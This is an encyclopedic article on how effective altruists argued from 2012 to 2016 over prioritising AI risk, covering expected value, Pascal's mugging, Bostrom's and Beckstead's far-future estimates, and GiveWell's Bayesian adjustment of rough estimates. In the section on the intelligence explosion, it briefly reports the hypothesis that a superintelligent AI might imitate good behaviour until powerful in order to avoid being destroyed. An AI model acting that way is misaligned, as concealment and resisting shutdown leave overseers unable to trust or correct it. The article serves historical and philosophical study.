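# Resistance within effective altruism to prioritizing AI risk, 2012–2016

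## Effective altruism and AI risk around 2012

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In its early years, many members gave to programmes against poverty and disease in poor countries. Others thought AI risk mattered more, meaning the risk that AI systems far more capable than people cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Between 2012 and 2016, effective altruists argued over whether AI safety work (research, policy and advocacy to reduce that risk) deserved priority over programmes with measured results, such as handing out malaria nets. Several of the leading doubters were founders or active members of the movement. Both sides asked how much good a donation does, but they disagreed about how to answer honestly when nobody can measure the result.

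### The groups that became effective altruism

The oldest of the charity-minded groups is GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. It began with eight friends in the finance industry who spent their spare time researching where to give. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations what they had learned, and the foundations refused to share it. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and left their jobs to work on GiveWell full-time. Its top charities for 2013 are fairly typical of what it recommends: one distributes malaria nets, one treats parasitic worms, and one gives cash to poor households.

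The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in November 2009, asking people to commit a significant share of their income to cost-effective charities. Ord drew on Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save strangers far away. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* reports Ord's estimate that an academic who kept living like a student could pay to cure some 42,000 people of blindness over a career, at about £24 each. Within a year 64 people had joined, and Giving What We Can valued their pledges at $21 million.

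In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good (the name is the number of working hours in a career). To hire staff, the two Oxford groups needed a joint legal body. In December 2011 seventeen people voted to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism", as MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. They had not meant the phrase to name a movement. Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) lists eight labels then in use, among them "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy". In February 2013 Kaufman added that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

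Kaufman listed GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as groups in this movement, but no organization that worked on AI. Most people who worried about AI came from outside the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. According to the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization's name since 2013, Yudkowsky had concluded by 2003 that such machines might not share human values, and the Institute turned most of its research to that problem.

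Progress was slower than Yudkowsky wanted, so he decided to teach other people the habits of reasoning he thought they would need to take part in the research. He wrote first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 his posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, a community site about rationality. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the site's peak activity to 2011–2013, when effective altruism was acquiring its name. The two communities overlapped heavily. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became the movement's largest funder, later described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community.

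Effective altruism brought together two traditions. GiveWell's staff had learned to distrust charities that could not show results, and the Singularity Institute's staff could not show results of that kind because they worked on an event that had never happened.

### Expected value, existential risk and the intelligence explosion

Both sides reasoned with expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. The first will certainly save 10 lives. The second has a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives and will otherwise achieve nothing. Their expected values are 10 lives and 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value alone picks the second, even though it will probably fail. But if its real chance of success is 0.1 per cent, its expected value is only 5 lives,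 and the first project is the better choice. One failed attempt would hardly help the donor tell which probability was right. Much of the later dispute concerned what to do with small probabilities that are this hard to test.

The stakes in the AI case come from the idea of existential risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the damage had to be permanent, Bostrom excluded even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, since humanity could eventually recover from either. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. By Bostrom's estimates, they could include so many people that even a tiny reduction in the risk has a very large expected value.

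In 2012, the usual argument that AI would pose such a risk started from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that many people had questioned the argument.

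The Institute briefly set out the danger in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues. They dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and considered indifference the more plausible threat. A superintelligent system pursuing a goal other than human survival might use the scarce resources people need to live. It might also imitate good behaviour until it was powerful, since being destroyed would keep it from its goal. They were less sure how fast AI would improve. Each improvement would help the AI find further ones, but the easiest would come first and returns might then diminish. They still expected a fast intelligence explosion, partly because cheap hardware might already be available when someone wrote the right software.

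Their remedy was "Friendly AI", a system that would keep its benevolent motives while rewriting its own code. They conceded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that nobody could be confident of seeing it within a few decades. They also said the Institute was too small to do all the necessary research, and hoped to start work that others would continue. A sceptical donor could accept nearly all of this and still question what another thousand dollars would achieve.

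### Pascal's mugging

The phrase sceptics used most often was "Pascal's mugging", which they took from Yudkowsky. It alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Philosophers' standard reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish exactly the believers whom others reward, so the infinities can be made to cancel.

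In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's wager with finite numbers. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

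The mugger's story is almost certainly a lie, but even a tiny chance that it is true causes a problem. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal rule for assigning probabilities, Solomonoff induction, under which every extra bit of information needed to specify a hypothesis halves its probability. A mugger needs only a few more bits to add another arrow to a number like 3^^^^3. This reduces the probability of the threat by a modest factor but increases the number of victims beyond comprehension, so the expected number of victims keeps rising. Yudkowsky gave the example of a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying that number by 3^^^^3 still gives more or less 3^^^^3.

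One reader tried to resolve the problem by asking why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. If both were equally likely, the two possibilities would cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already noted in the post that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, even a tiny difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, determines the decision.

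Two years later, Bostrom turned the puzzle into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and has to negotiate. He first offers Pascal money, and Pascal has a good defence, because he trusts the promise less as it grows. Pascal might give a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man comes back tomorrow with ten times the contents of the wallet, but he thinks a return of 2,000 times is much less likely, since the man probably does not have that much money.

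The mugger then claims magic powers and asks for the probability that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because he has fixed this probability before hearing the offer, the mugger can make a promise large enough to outweigh it. If the wallet is worth one happy day, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days makes the exchange exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which brings the expected gain to nearly 100 happy days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Bostrom's Pascal sets no limit on how good an outcome can be and is not averse to risk, and a reader who rejects the conclusion can start by questioning either assumption.

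Neither author recommended paying the mugger. Yudkowsky presented the case as an unsolved problem in how to build an AI, because a person would dismiss the mugger but a machine that followed the formal rule would not. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but distrusted this fix because it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. He had no "satisfactory resolution as yet" and invited philosophers to find one. Critics soon used the example against the charity he had co-founded.

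### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute, 2010–2012

Karnofsky was among the first to do so. GiveWell's readers had asked several times what he thought of the Institute, and in June 2010 he answered in a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the Institute was a strong giving opportunity, but he planned to learn more and said he might change his mind in either direction. He had read LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, had talked to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, and planned to attend the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. He encouraged interested readers to do the same.

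In August, in the comments under the post, a reader named Paul Crowley asked whether any charity for people alive today could match one that achieved even a fairly small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the statement as worded, but not with the conclusion people drew from it, that existential risk charities were the best ones to support. He had not yet heard of a project that he expected to achieve such a reduction. He thought a project that really cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would be worth a lot of investment.

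He was bothered that the arguments depended so little on facts. They would have sounded about equally good whatever the state of the world, whoever wanted the money, and whatever they planned to do with it. He thought projects with some visible result in the short or medium term were more accountable and more likely to succeed. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity's attempt to reduce the risk brought on the disaster. This was a reasonable question about an organization that had started out trying to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

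Nick Beckstead, who would write a doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, pressed Karnofsky on the mugging comparison. A voter in some American swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a mugging. By the same reasoning, a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by 1 per cent, or a reduction of one in a billion, should be respectable too. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that much. With roughly seven billion people then alive, that reduction would save only seven expected lives among them, so the case for putting AI risk first relied on counting future generations.

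Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. By a "mugging" he meant a case where the size of the payoff was supposed to decide the matter even though he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very small. Beckstead answered that one can often set a minimum for a probability without having an estimate of it. He could not say how likely the copper market was to boom in thirty years, but he would put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

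This argument is persuasive about the danger itself but gives weaker support to any particular charity. A small organization might raise the risk instead of lowering it, and the difference between those two chances has no obvious minimum and could be negative. Karnofsky said that he could not comfortably place the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, and added that someone confident of a figure above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion. He thought that most supporters of existential risk charities gave such doubts too little weight and that most non-supporters were "overly dismissive".

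Karnofsky kept looking into the Singularity Institute after his 2010 post. Open Philanthropy lists conversations in 2011 between GiveWell and people from the Institute, and others with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a major donor to the Institute. In January 2012, when a reader asked whether his position had changed, Karnofsky said that he still endorsed all three points of the 2010 post. He had gathered from a first interview that the Institute could not use more money. Its representatives had since implied that it could, but had shown little interest in explaining how. Four months later he published a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong.

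### Main events, 2011–2016

- **2011:** GiveWell forms a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- **August 2011:** Karnofsky publishes his case against taking expected-value estimates literally.
- **December 2011:** A vote in Oxford produces the name "Centre for Effective Altruism".
- **May 2012:** Karnofsky posts "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong.
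- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, and its staff join those of GiveWell and 80,000 Hours at the first EA Summit.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*, and GiveWell and Good Ventures name their partnership the Open Philanthropy Project.
- **March 2015:** The Open Philanthropy Project names AI risk a priority cause, a step recorded in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).
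- **August 2015:** The journalist Dylan Matthews criticizes the movement's attention to AI after attending the EA Global conference.
- **May 2016:** MIRI announces a research agenda on machine learning alongside its more theoretical one.
- **2016:** The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, opens.

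## The case for putting AI risk first

Advocates of AI safety work gave two arguments for putting it first. The first was that the future is so large that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything a donor can do for people alive today. The second was that AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe this century if nobody acts, that hardly anyone is trying to prevent it, and that more work has a real chance of helping. A donor can accept either argument and reject the other, but critics often treated them as one.

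MIRI argued both from the number of future people and from the likelihood of the danger, which may help explain the confusion. Its short profile for a book on effective altruism (MIRI 2014) began with the point that future people vastly outnumber present ones, and only then turned to AI. A year later, *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) based the case on how likely the danger was. MIRI wrote that it would give AI research lower priority if it thought the risks very unlikely to arise.

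### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second settlement is delayed. The loss is far larger if minds can be simulated. Bostrom used estimates that a star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that a brain performs about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds, and about 10^29 possible lives would be lost each second.

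Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay space settlement by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk.

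Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom applied the same reasoning to much smaller reductions in risk. His cautious estimate leaves out space settlement and software minds. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

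Bostrom's larger estimate, which includes software minds spread through space, is 10^52 lives. He gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considered reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. He valued this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. But his own inputs give 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30, so the published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting it strengthens his case, but Karnofsky had complained in 2010 that arguments for existential risk charities depended too little on facts, and an error of this size makes no difference to Bostrom's conclusion.

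The number of future lives also depends on what happens after the present danger has passed. Thorstad later argued, in a series of posts called *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that such estimates have inflated the value of reducing the risk. If every future century carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries instead of ten million. At a billion people per century, that would make 10^11 future lives, and Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 would save 1,000 of them. To save a hundred million, as in the original estimate, the risk of extinction would have to become very low and stay low.

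### Beckstead's case for shaping the far future

Beckstead gave the fullest version of the argument in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He estimated the expected length of humanity's future, allowing for the possibility that humanity does not last. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that our descendants survive for a billion years below 1 per cent. If they survive that long, he gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. Settling many places would protect them because a single disaster could no longer kill everyone. On these figures, the expected length of the future is at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years.

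Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years to humanity's future. Beckstead compared this with a spectacular success for ordinary charity that made the present century go twice as well. That success would be worth one extra century, so the small reduction in risk would be 100 times better. He thought humanity could probably achieve such a reduction, since it had already cut its nuclear arsenals, tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth and set up disease surveillance.

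The calculation has four moral premises:

- Each long period of history adds value independently of the others.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- It does not matter when a period occurs.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Someone might reject the first premise by arguing that another good century matters less when there have already been many. Beckstead replied by imagining world leaders who decide to build a defence against asteroids, then learn that a vast and happy civilization once existed in an unreachable part of the universe. It would be odd for them to care less about the defence because of this. The last premise leads to the problem of Pascal's mugging, which Beckstead admitted he could not solve.

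Beckstead thought the general course of the far future mattered most, but he did not conclude that AI, or even existential risk, came first. Lastingly improving values or political institutions might be easier than preventing extinction. Ordinary charity could also affect the far future. In one rough calculation, speeding up development by a year slightly lowered the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone, which added 100 expected years. He allowed that someone else's calculation might show a loss of 100 years instead. A donor who agreed with the dissertation could therefore still give to a poverty charity if its indirect effects were good enough. "I don't have great confidence in my thesis," he wrote, though he thought most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

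### Whether future people count equally

Both authors counted a life in the distant future as much as a life today. Readers who find this excessive might count it for a tenth as much, but this changes less than one might expect. Twelve future generations, each as large as the present population, would still count for more in total than everyone alive now. The calculations above come out as follows when future lives count for less:

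| Weight of a future life | Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction, in present lives | Beckstead's one-in-a-million reduction, compared with doubling the value of this century |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 million | 100 times as good |
| One tenth | 10 million | 10 times as good |
| One hundredth | 1 million | Equally good |

Beckstead held that the far future would still be very important at a weight of 1 per cent. On his own cautious figures, however, its advantage over the best imaginable ordinary charity disappears at about that weight.

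A discount that compounds every year has a much larger effect. At 5 per cent a year, all the years from now on are together worth about 21 times the present one, so the far future hardly matters. Many economists discount future benefits this way, but few philosophers do. Beckstead replied with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now. The injury is the same, but a 5 per cent discount makes the earlier one more than a hundred times worse.

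Many people object to the premise that a period with happy people in it is better than an empty one. They say that people who are never born lose nothing, so nobody is worse off. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. In its strict form, the view holds that creating happy people has no value in itself and that human extinction is bad only for the people it harms. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said while interviewing Beckstead for MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) that he commonly heard this answer from people who didn't know its name.

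Beckstead answered that the reasoning has implausible implications. If nobody can be better off for never having existed, there is nothing bad about conceiving a child who will live for a few years in constant pain. If a defender replies that miserable lives make an outcome worse but happy lives don't make it better, then a future in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people have a terrible disease is worse than a future with no people at all. He also imagined everyone freely agreeing to have no children and becoming slightly better off as a result. The strict view implies that nothing of value would be lost when humanity died out.

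More moderate views give possible people some weight, but less than other people. Beckstead thought these views went wrong in everyday cases. If a health programme can protect either toddlers alive today or a larger number who will be born in a few years, it is hard to believe the programme should choose the smaller group because the others do not exist yet.

He conceded that counting everyone equally also suggests that paying couples to have ten happy children does more good than restoring sight to ten blind people, which few donors would accept. His cases show that the strict view is hard to hold consistently, but they are less likely to persuade someone who has thought about painless extinction and does not find it tragic, because that judgement is the point in dispute.

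Bostrom had already worked out the implications for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, and called reducing the risk very important but "not completely dominating". However, if new technology might let people alive today live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they would have an enormous personal stake in that future and a reason to develop the technology quickly. Without that possibility, a donor with this view has to compare AI with malaria on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it.

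### The danger this century

By 2015, MIRI was calling the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, "high-probability if we do nothing to avert it". Researchers were spending thousands of hours making AI more capable, aiming for systems that could outperform people at any intellectual task. MIRI expected them to succeed eventually, possibly within a few decades and quite plausibly within the century. It thought disaster would be much less likely if the field also worked on making such systems safe. It rejected Pascalian arguments and did not want effective altruists to donate "just in case". It expected people who strongly disagreed with its view of where AI was heading to work on something else.

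MIRI did not say how high the probability was. Beckstead reported that some people who had studied existential risks carefully put the total from all causes above 10 per cent for the next century, but he warned that such estimates were subjective and came from a self-selected group. If, for illustration, AI alone carried a 10 per cent risk of killing the seven billion people alive in the early 2010s, research that lowered the risk to 9.9 per cent would save seven million expected lives, without counting anyone unborn. If that research cost a billion dollars, each life would cost only about $140. But nobody had measured either the risk or how much the research would reduce it. If the risk were 0.01 per cent and the research reduced it by the same proportion, each life would cost about $140,000.

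### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compared causes with a three-part test. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money are already devoted to it. Tractability is how much progress additional work would make. Neglectedness matters because the first people in a field usually take the most promising projects. One more researcher also enlarges a field of five by 20 per cent, but a field of 5,000 by only 0.02 per cent. A cause has to do reasonably well on all three, since spending money on even an enormous problem does no good if nothing can be done about it.

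AI risk did best on scale. MIRI argued that advanced AI could bring benefits lasting billions of years or make humanity extinct, and that no other development had more "upside or downside". AI risk also did well on neglectedness, since perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on Friendly AI. That count covered only people explicitly devoted to MIRI's own kind of research, and it could also have been small because most experts saw nothing useful to do yet.

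To show that the work was tractable, MIRI listed problems its researchers were tackling, including how to give an AI desirable goals, how to keep those goals stable as the AI modifies itself, and how to make advanced AIs cooperate with one another. MIRI reported "clear conceptual progress" and said the work was urgent because such mathematical problems often take decades to solve and smarter-than-human AI might arrive with little warning. Whether anyone could make useful progress so early was a separate dispute. The list showed that researchers had something to work on, but it was weak evidence that their answers would make a future AI safer.

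Muehlhauser had acknowledged this gap in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). There he gave a five-step version of the argument, which Beckstead had suggested without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
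4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most dubious and least explored. Research on strategy, better technological forecasting, or spreading effective altruism itself might do more to make AI go well. He also said a conventional health programme could matter more, though he did not think it likely. For example, curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, who might help humanity through the century's dangers.

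## GiveWell's argument against literal expected-value estimates

The arguments for putting AI first rely on multiplying a small reduction in risk by a very large benefit, and most of the figures are guesses. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Karnofsky argued that donors should not take the product of such guesses at face value, even when the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. GiveWell published the post nine months before Karnofsky's long critique of the Singularity Institute. The post is about charity in general, and its first example of the mistake is a calculation about deworming.

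### The approach Karnofsky opposed

Karnofsky criticised what he called the explicit expected-value approach, in which a donor estimates how much good each programme does per dollar, often by multiplying several rough figures, and gives to whichever comes out highest. The donor may admit that an estimate is extremely rough, but sees no reason to lower it, because it could as easily be too low. The donor treats doubts about the charity running the programme as one more factor to multiply by. If the charity has a 75 per cent chance of failing, the donor cuts the estimate to a quarter, which is still huge if the original figure was large enough.

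The deworming example came from William MacAskill, who then went by Will Crouch and had debated GiveWell in 2010 on behalf of Giving What We Can. The charity Deworm the World spent about 74 per cent of its money on deworming programmes. A standard reference work put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life gained. MacAskill assumed that the charity wasted the rest of its money, which raised the cost to $3.40 / 0.74 = $4.60. This was still very good, so he thought GiveWell could recommend the charity without looking into its other work. Karnofsky also mentioned people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value.

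Karnofsky's first objections were informal. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. Going by the estimates alone, that person should let the child drown. Karnofsky also thought the approach gave people too little reason to check their beliefs. Someone convinced that trying to control the weather had by far the highest expected value could hardly justify a costly study of whether they had any power over it. This example is weaker than the others, since a good calculation can include the value of finding out that the money does nothing. A donor who relied on literal estimates would also have no defence against Pascal's mugging.

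Karnofsky also worried about incentives, because a charity with a high theoretical estimate could only lose by publishing details that might lower it. Beckstead replied that a sensible donor would count withholding such details as evidence against the charity. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics that followed, and wrote that he would probably keep his view even if the mathematics were flawed.

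### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky thought a choice between restaurants showed the problem most clearly. In his example, a new restaurant on the review site Yelp averages 5 stars from 3 reviews, and an older one averages 4.75 stars from 200. The older one is surely the safer choice, but ranking by average score puts the new one first.

BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by in effect giving each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, and a beer with a hundred 5-star reviews scored 4.88. By the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

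The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. A Bayesian adjustment moves the estimate towards the prior, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. Karnofsky saw two difficulties in doing this for charities. First, BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten reviews rather than one or a hundred, and he believed that an earlier change to this number had dramatically altered the rankings. Second, BeerAdvocate knew how good its average beer was, but nobody knew how much good the average charity did, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities.

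### The adjustment formula

Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky needed another measure of reliability. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. In the model, the donor's prior beliefs about a charity's value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The estimate equals the true value plus an error, which follows a bell curve centred on zero.

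Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 0 stands for an average charity and 1 for a charity better than about 84 per cent of the others. The prior gives a true value v a probability density proportional to e^(−v²/2). If the error has standard deviation s, the density of seeing an estimate x when the true value is v is proportional to e^(−(x−v)²/2s²). Bayes's rule multiplies these two expressions, which adds their exponents, and the result is greatest where v = (x − v)/s². Solving for v gives:

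v = x / (1 + s²)

The product is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. More generally, the adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). GiveWell's charts used an estimate of 10, ten standard deviations above the average charity. The adjusted value depends heavily on the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
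|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

A donor can take a precise estimate almost literally but should nearly ignore a very rough one. Every estimate in the table is unbiased, so showing that an estimate is unbiased is not enough to justify taking it literally.

### Why a larger claim can count for less

Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. Suppose someone claims that an action has a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X, and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claimed value of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to about 0.001. The more victims the mugger threatens, the less his threat should count. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person is easier to believe than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

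People who defend acting on tiny probabilities often grant that an estimate of an action's value, X, has a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless, but argue that the action is still worth at least 0.0001X. If X is one million, this discount leaves a value of 100, while Karnofsky's adjustment leaves about 0.000001. He concluded that a discount can look extremely cautious and still be much too small.

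The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. Karnofsky defended this assumption by arguing that a back-of-the-envelope estimate has about the same chance of being worthless however high it is. In the model, the chance that the charity is no better than average, based on the estimate alone, stays at 16 per cent. Ord doubted that the error should grow so quickly, and suggested the square root of X as one alternative. The adjusted value then becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising as the claim grows but never exceeds 1. If the error stays the same size, the adjusted value rises without limit.

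Another reader, Ron Noble, objected to the assumed shape of the error, which implies that the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be the worst ever. Karnofsky replied that if he had calculated that malaria nets saved a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake. This is a good reason to distrust an absurdly high figure, but it does not explain why the charity should be likely to do harm. A commenter on LessWrong, where Karnofsky had also posted GiveWell's argument, gave the example of preventing asteroid impacts. Such a programme will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world, but a bell curve implies that it is almost as likely to kill billions of people as to save them.

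If the true value must be either 0 or X, the claim's expected value is X times the probability that it is correct. A larger claim then has a lower expected value only if this probability falls faster than X rises. The probability may well fall that fast when a mugger makes up a number. This is less obvious when someone has estimated how many people could live in the future, since they did not choose a large number to get the money.

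### Adding independent evidence

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published in November 2011, Karnofsky used the same model to work out how a donor should respond to poor information. He assumed several independent, equally rough estimates for one charity, all equal to X. Averaging K such estimates divides the variance of the error by K, so the adjusted value becomes KX/(K + X²). A single estimate, however high, can raise the adjusted value to at most 0.5, while four can raise it to at most 1 and a hundred to at most 5. When there is little evidence, a donor therefore gains more from another independent check than from a higher estimate.

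Karnofsky warned that formal estimates are rarely independent, because people tend to use the same data and make the same simplifications. He recommended looking at a charity from many angles and searching for places where its story might not match reality, as an investigative journalist would. GiveWell already worked roughly this way. It required a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to pass a threshold, then looked for strong evidence rather than a higher estimate.

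This standard is difficult for an AI safety charity to meet. Outsiders can check its mathematics, its staff and its use of money, but they cannot observe whether its research prevents a catastrophe decades later. Checking one part of the argument in several ways does not make the other parts less uncertain.

### How much depends on the prior

Yudkowsky thought some of the charts showed that the model had gone wrong. In a comment that Shulman quoted under the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's second post, he wrote that the prior and the evidence "can't possibly both be correct". For the estimate of 10 with an error of 1, the prior implies that an estimate that high should occur less than once in a trillion times, so seeing one is a reason to question the model instead of settling on 5. This objection is weak for very rough estimates, which matter most for existential risk. When the error is 10,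 an estimate of at least 10 occurs about one time in six.

Shulman's own objection was more damaging. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. But vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and Shulman thought smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution had also done far more good than typical charity. Someone who really held a normal prior could never believe in these successes, because a hoax would always seem more likely.

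He added what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a long future, some past work was immensely cost-effective, such as the search for dangerous asteroids, which found 90 per cent of the largest ones for a few million dollars a year. A normally distributed prior practically rules out charities that cost-effective, so it implies that humanity almost certainly has no long future, a conclusion nobody should be able to reach by reasoning alone.

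Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over the number of lives saved. He considered a log-normal prior defensible. Under that prior, the logarithm of a charity's value is normally distributed, so some charities can be thousands of times better than others. He thought his analysis would still apply, but a worked example shows that only part of it does.

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of a charity's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The median charity is then worth 1, and about one in six is worth more than 10. A rough calculation puts one charity at 10^10, with an error of 3 in the logarithm, so it could easily be a thousand times too high or too low. Applying the formula to the logarithms gives 10 / (1 + 3²) = 1. The adjusted median is 10^1, or 10, a billionth of the original estimate.

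But a donor who wants the highest expected value needs the mean, and a few very high values pull the mean of a log-normal distribution above its median. The adjusted logarithm has a variance of 0.9, so the mean is 10^(1 + 0.9 × ln 10 / 2), or about 110, compared with about 14 before the donor saw the estimate. The adjustment greatly reduces the huge claim, but the estimate still raises the charity's expected value almost eightfold.

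| Estimate | Error in the logarithm | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.3 | about 700 |
| 10^10 | 3 | about 110 |
| 10^20 | 3 | about 1,100 |
| 10^10 | 10 | about 17 |

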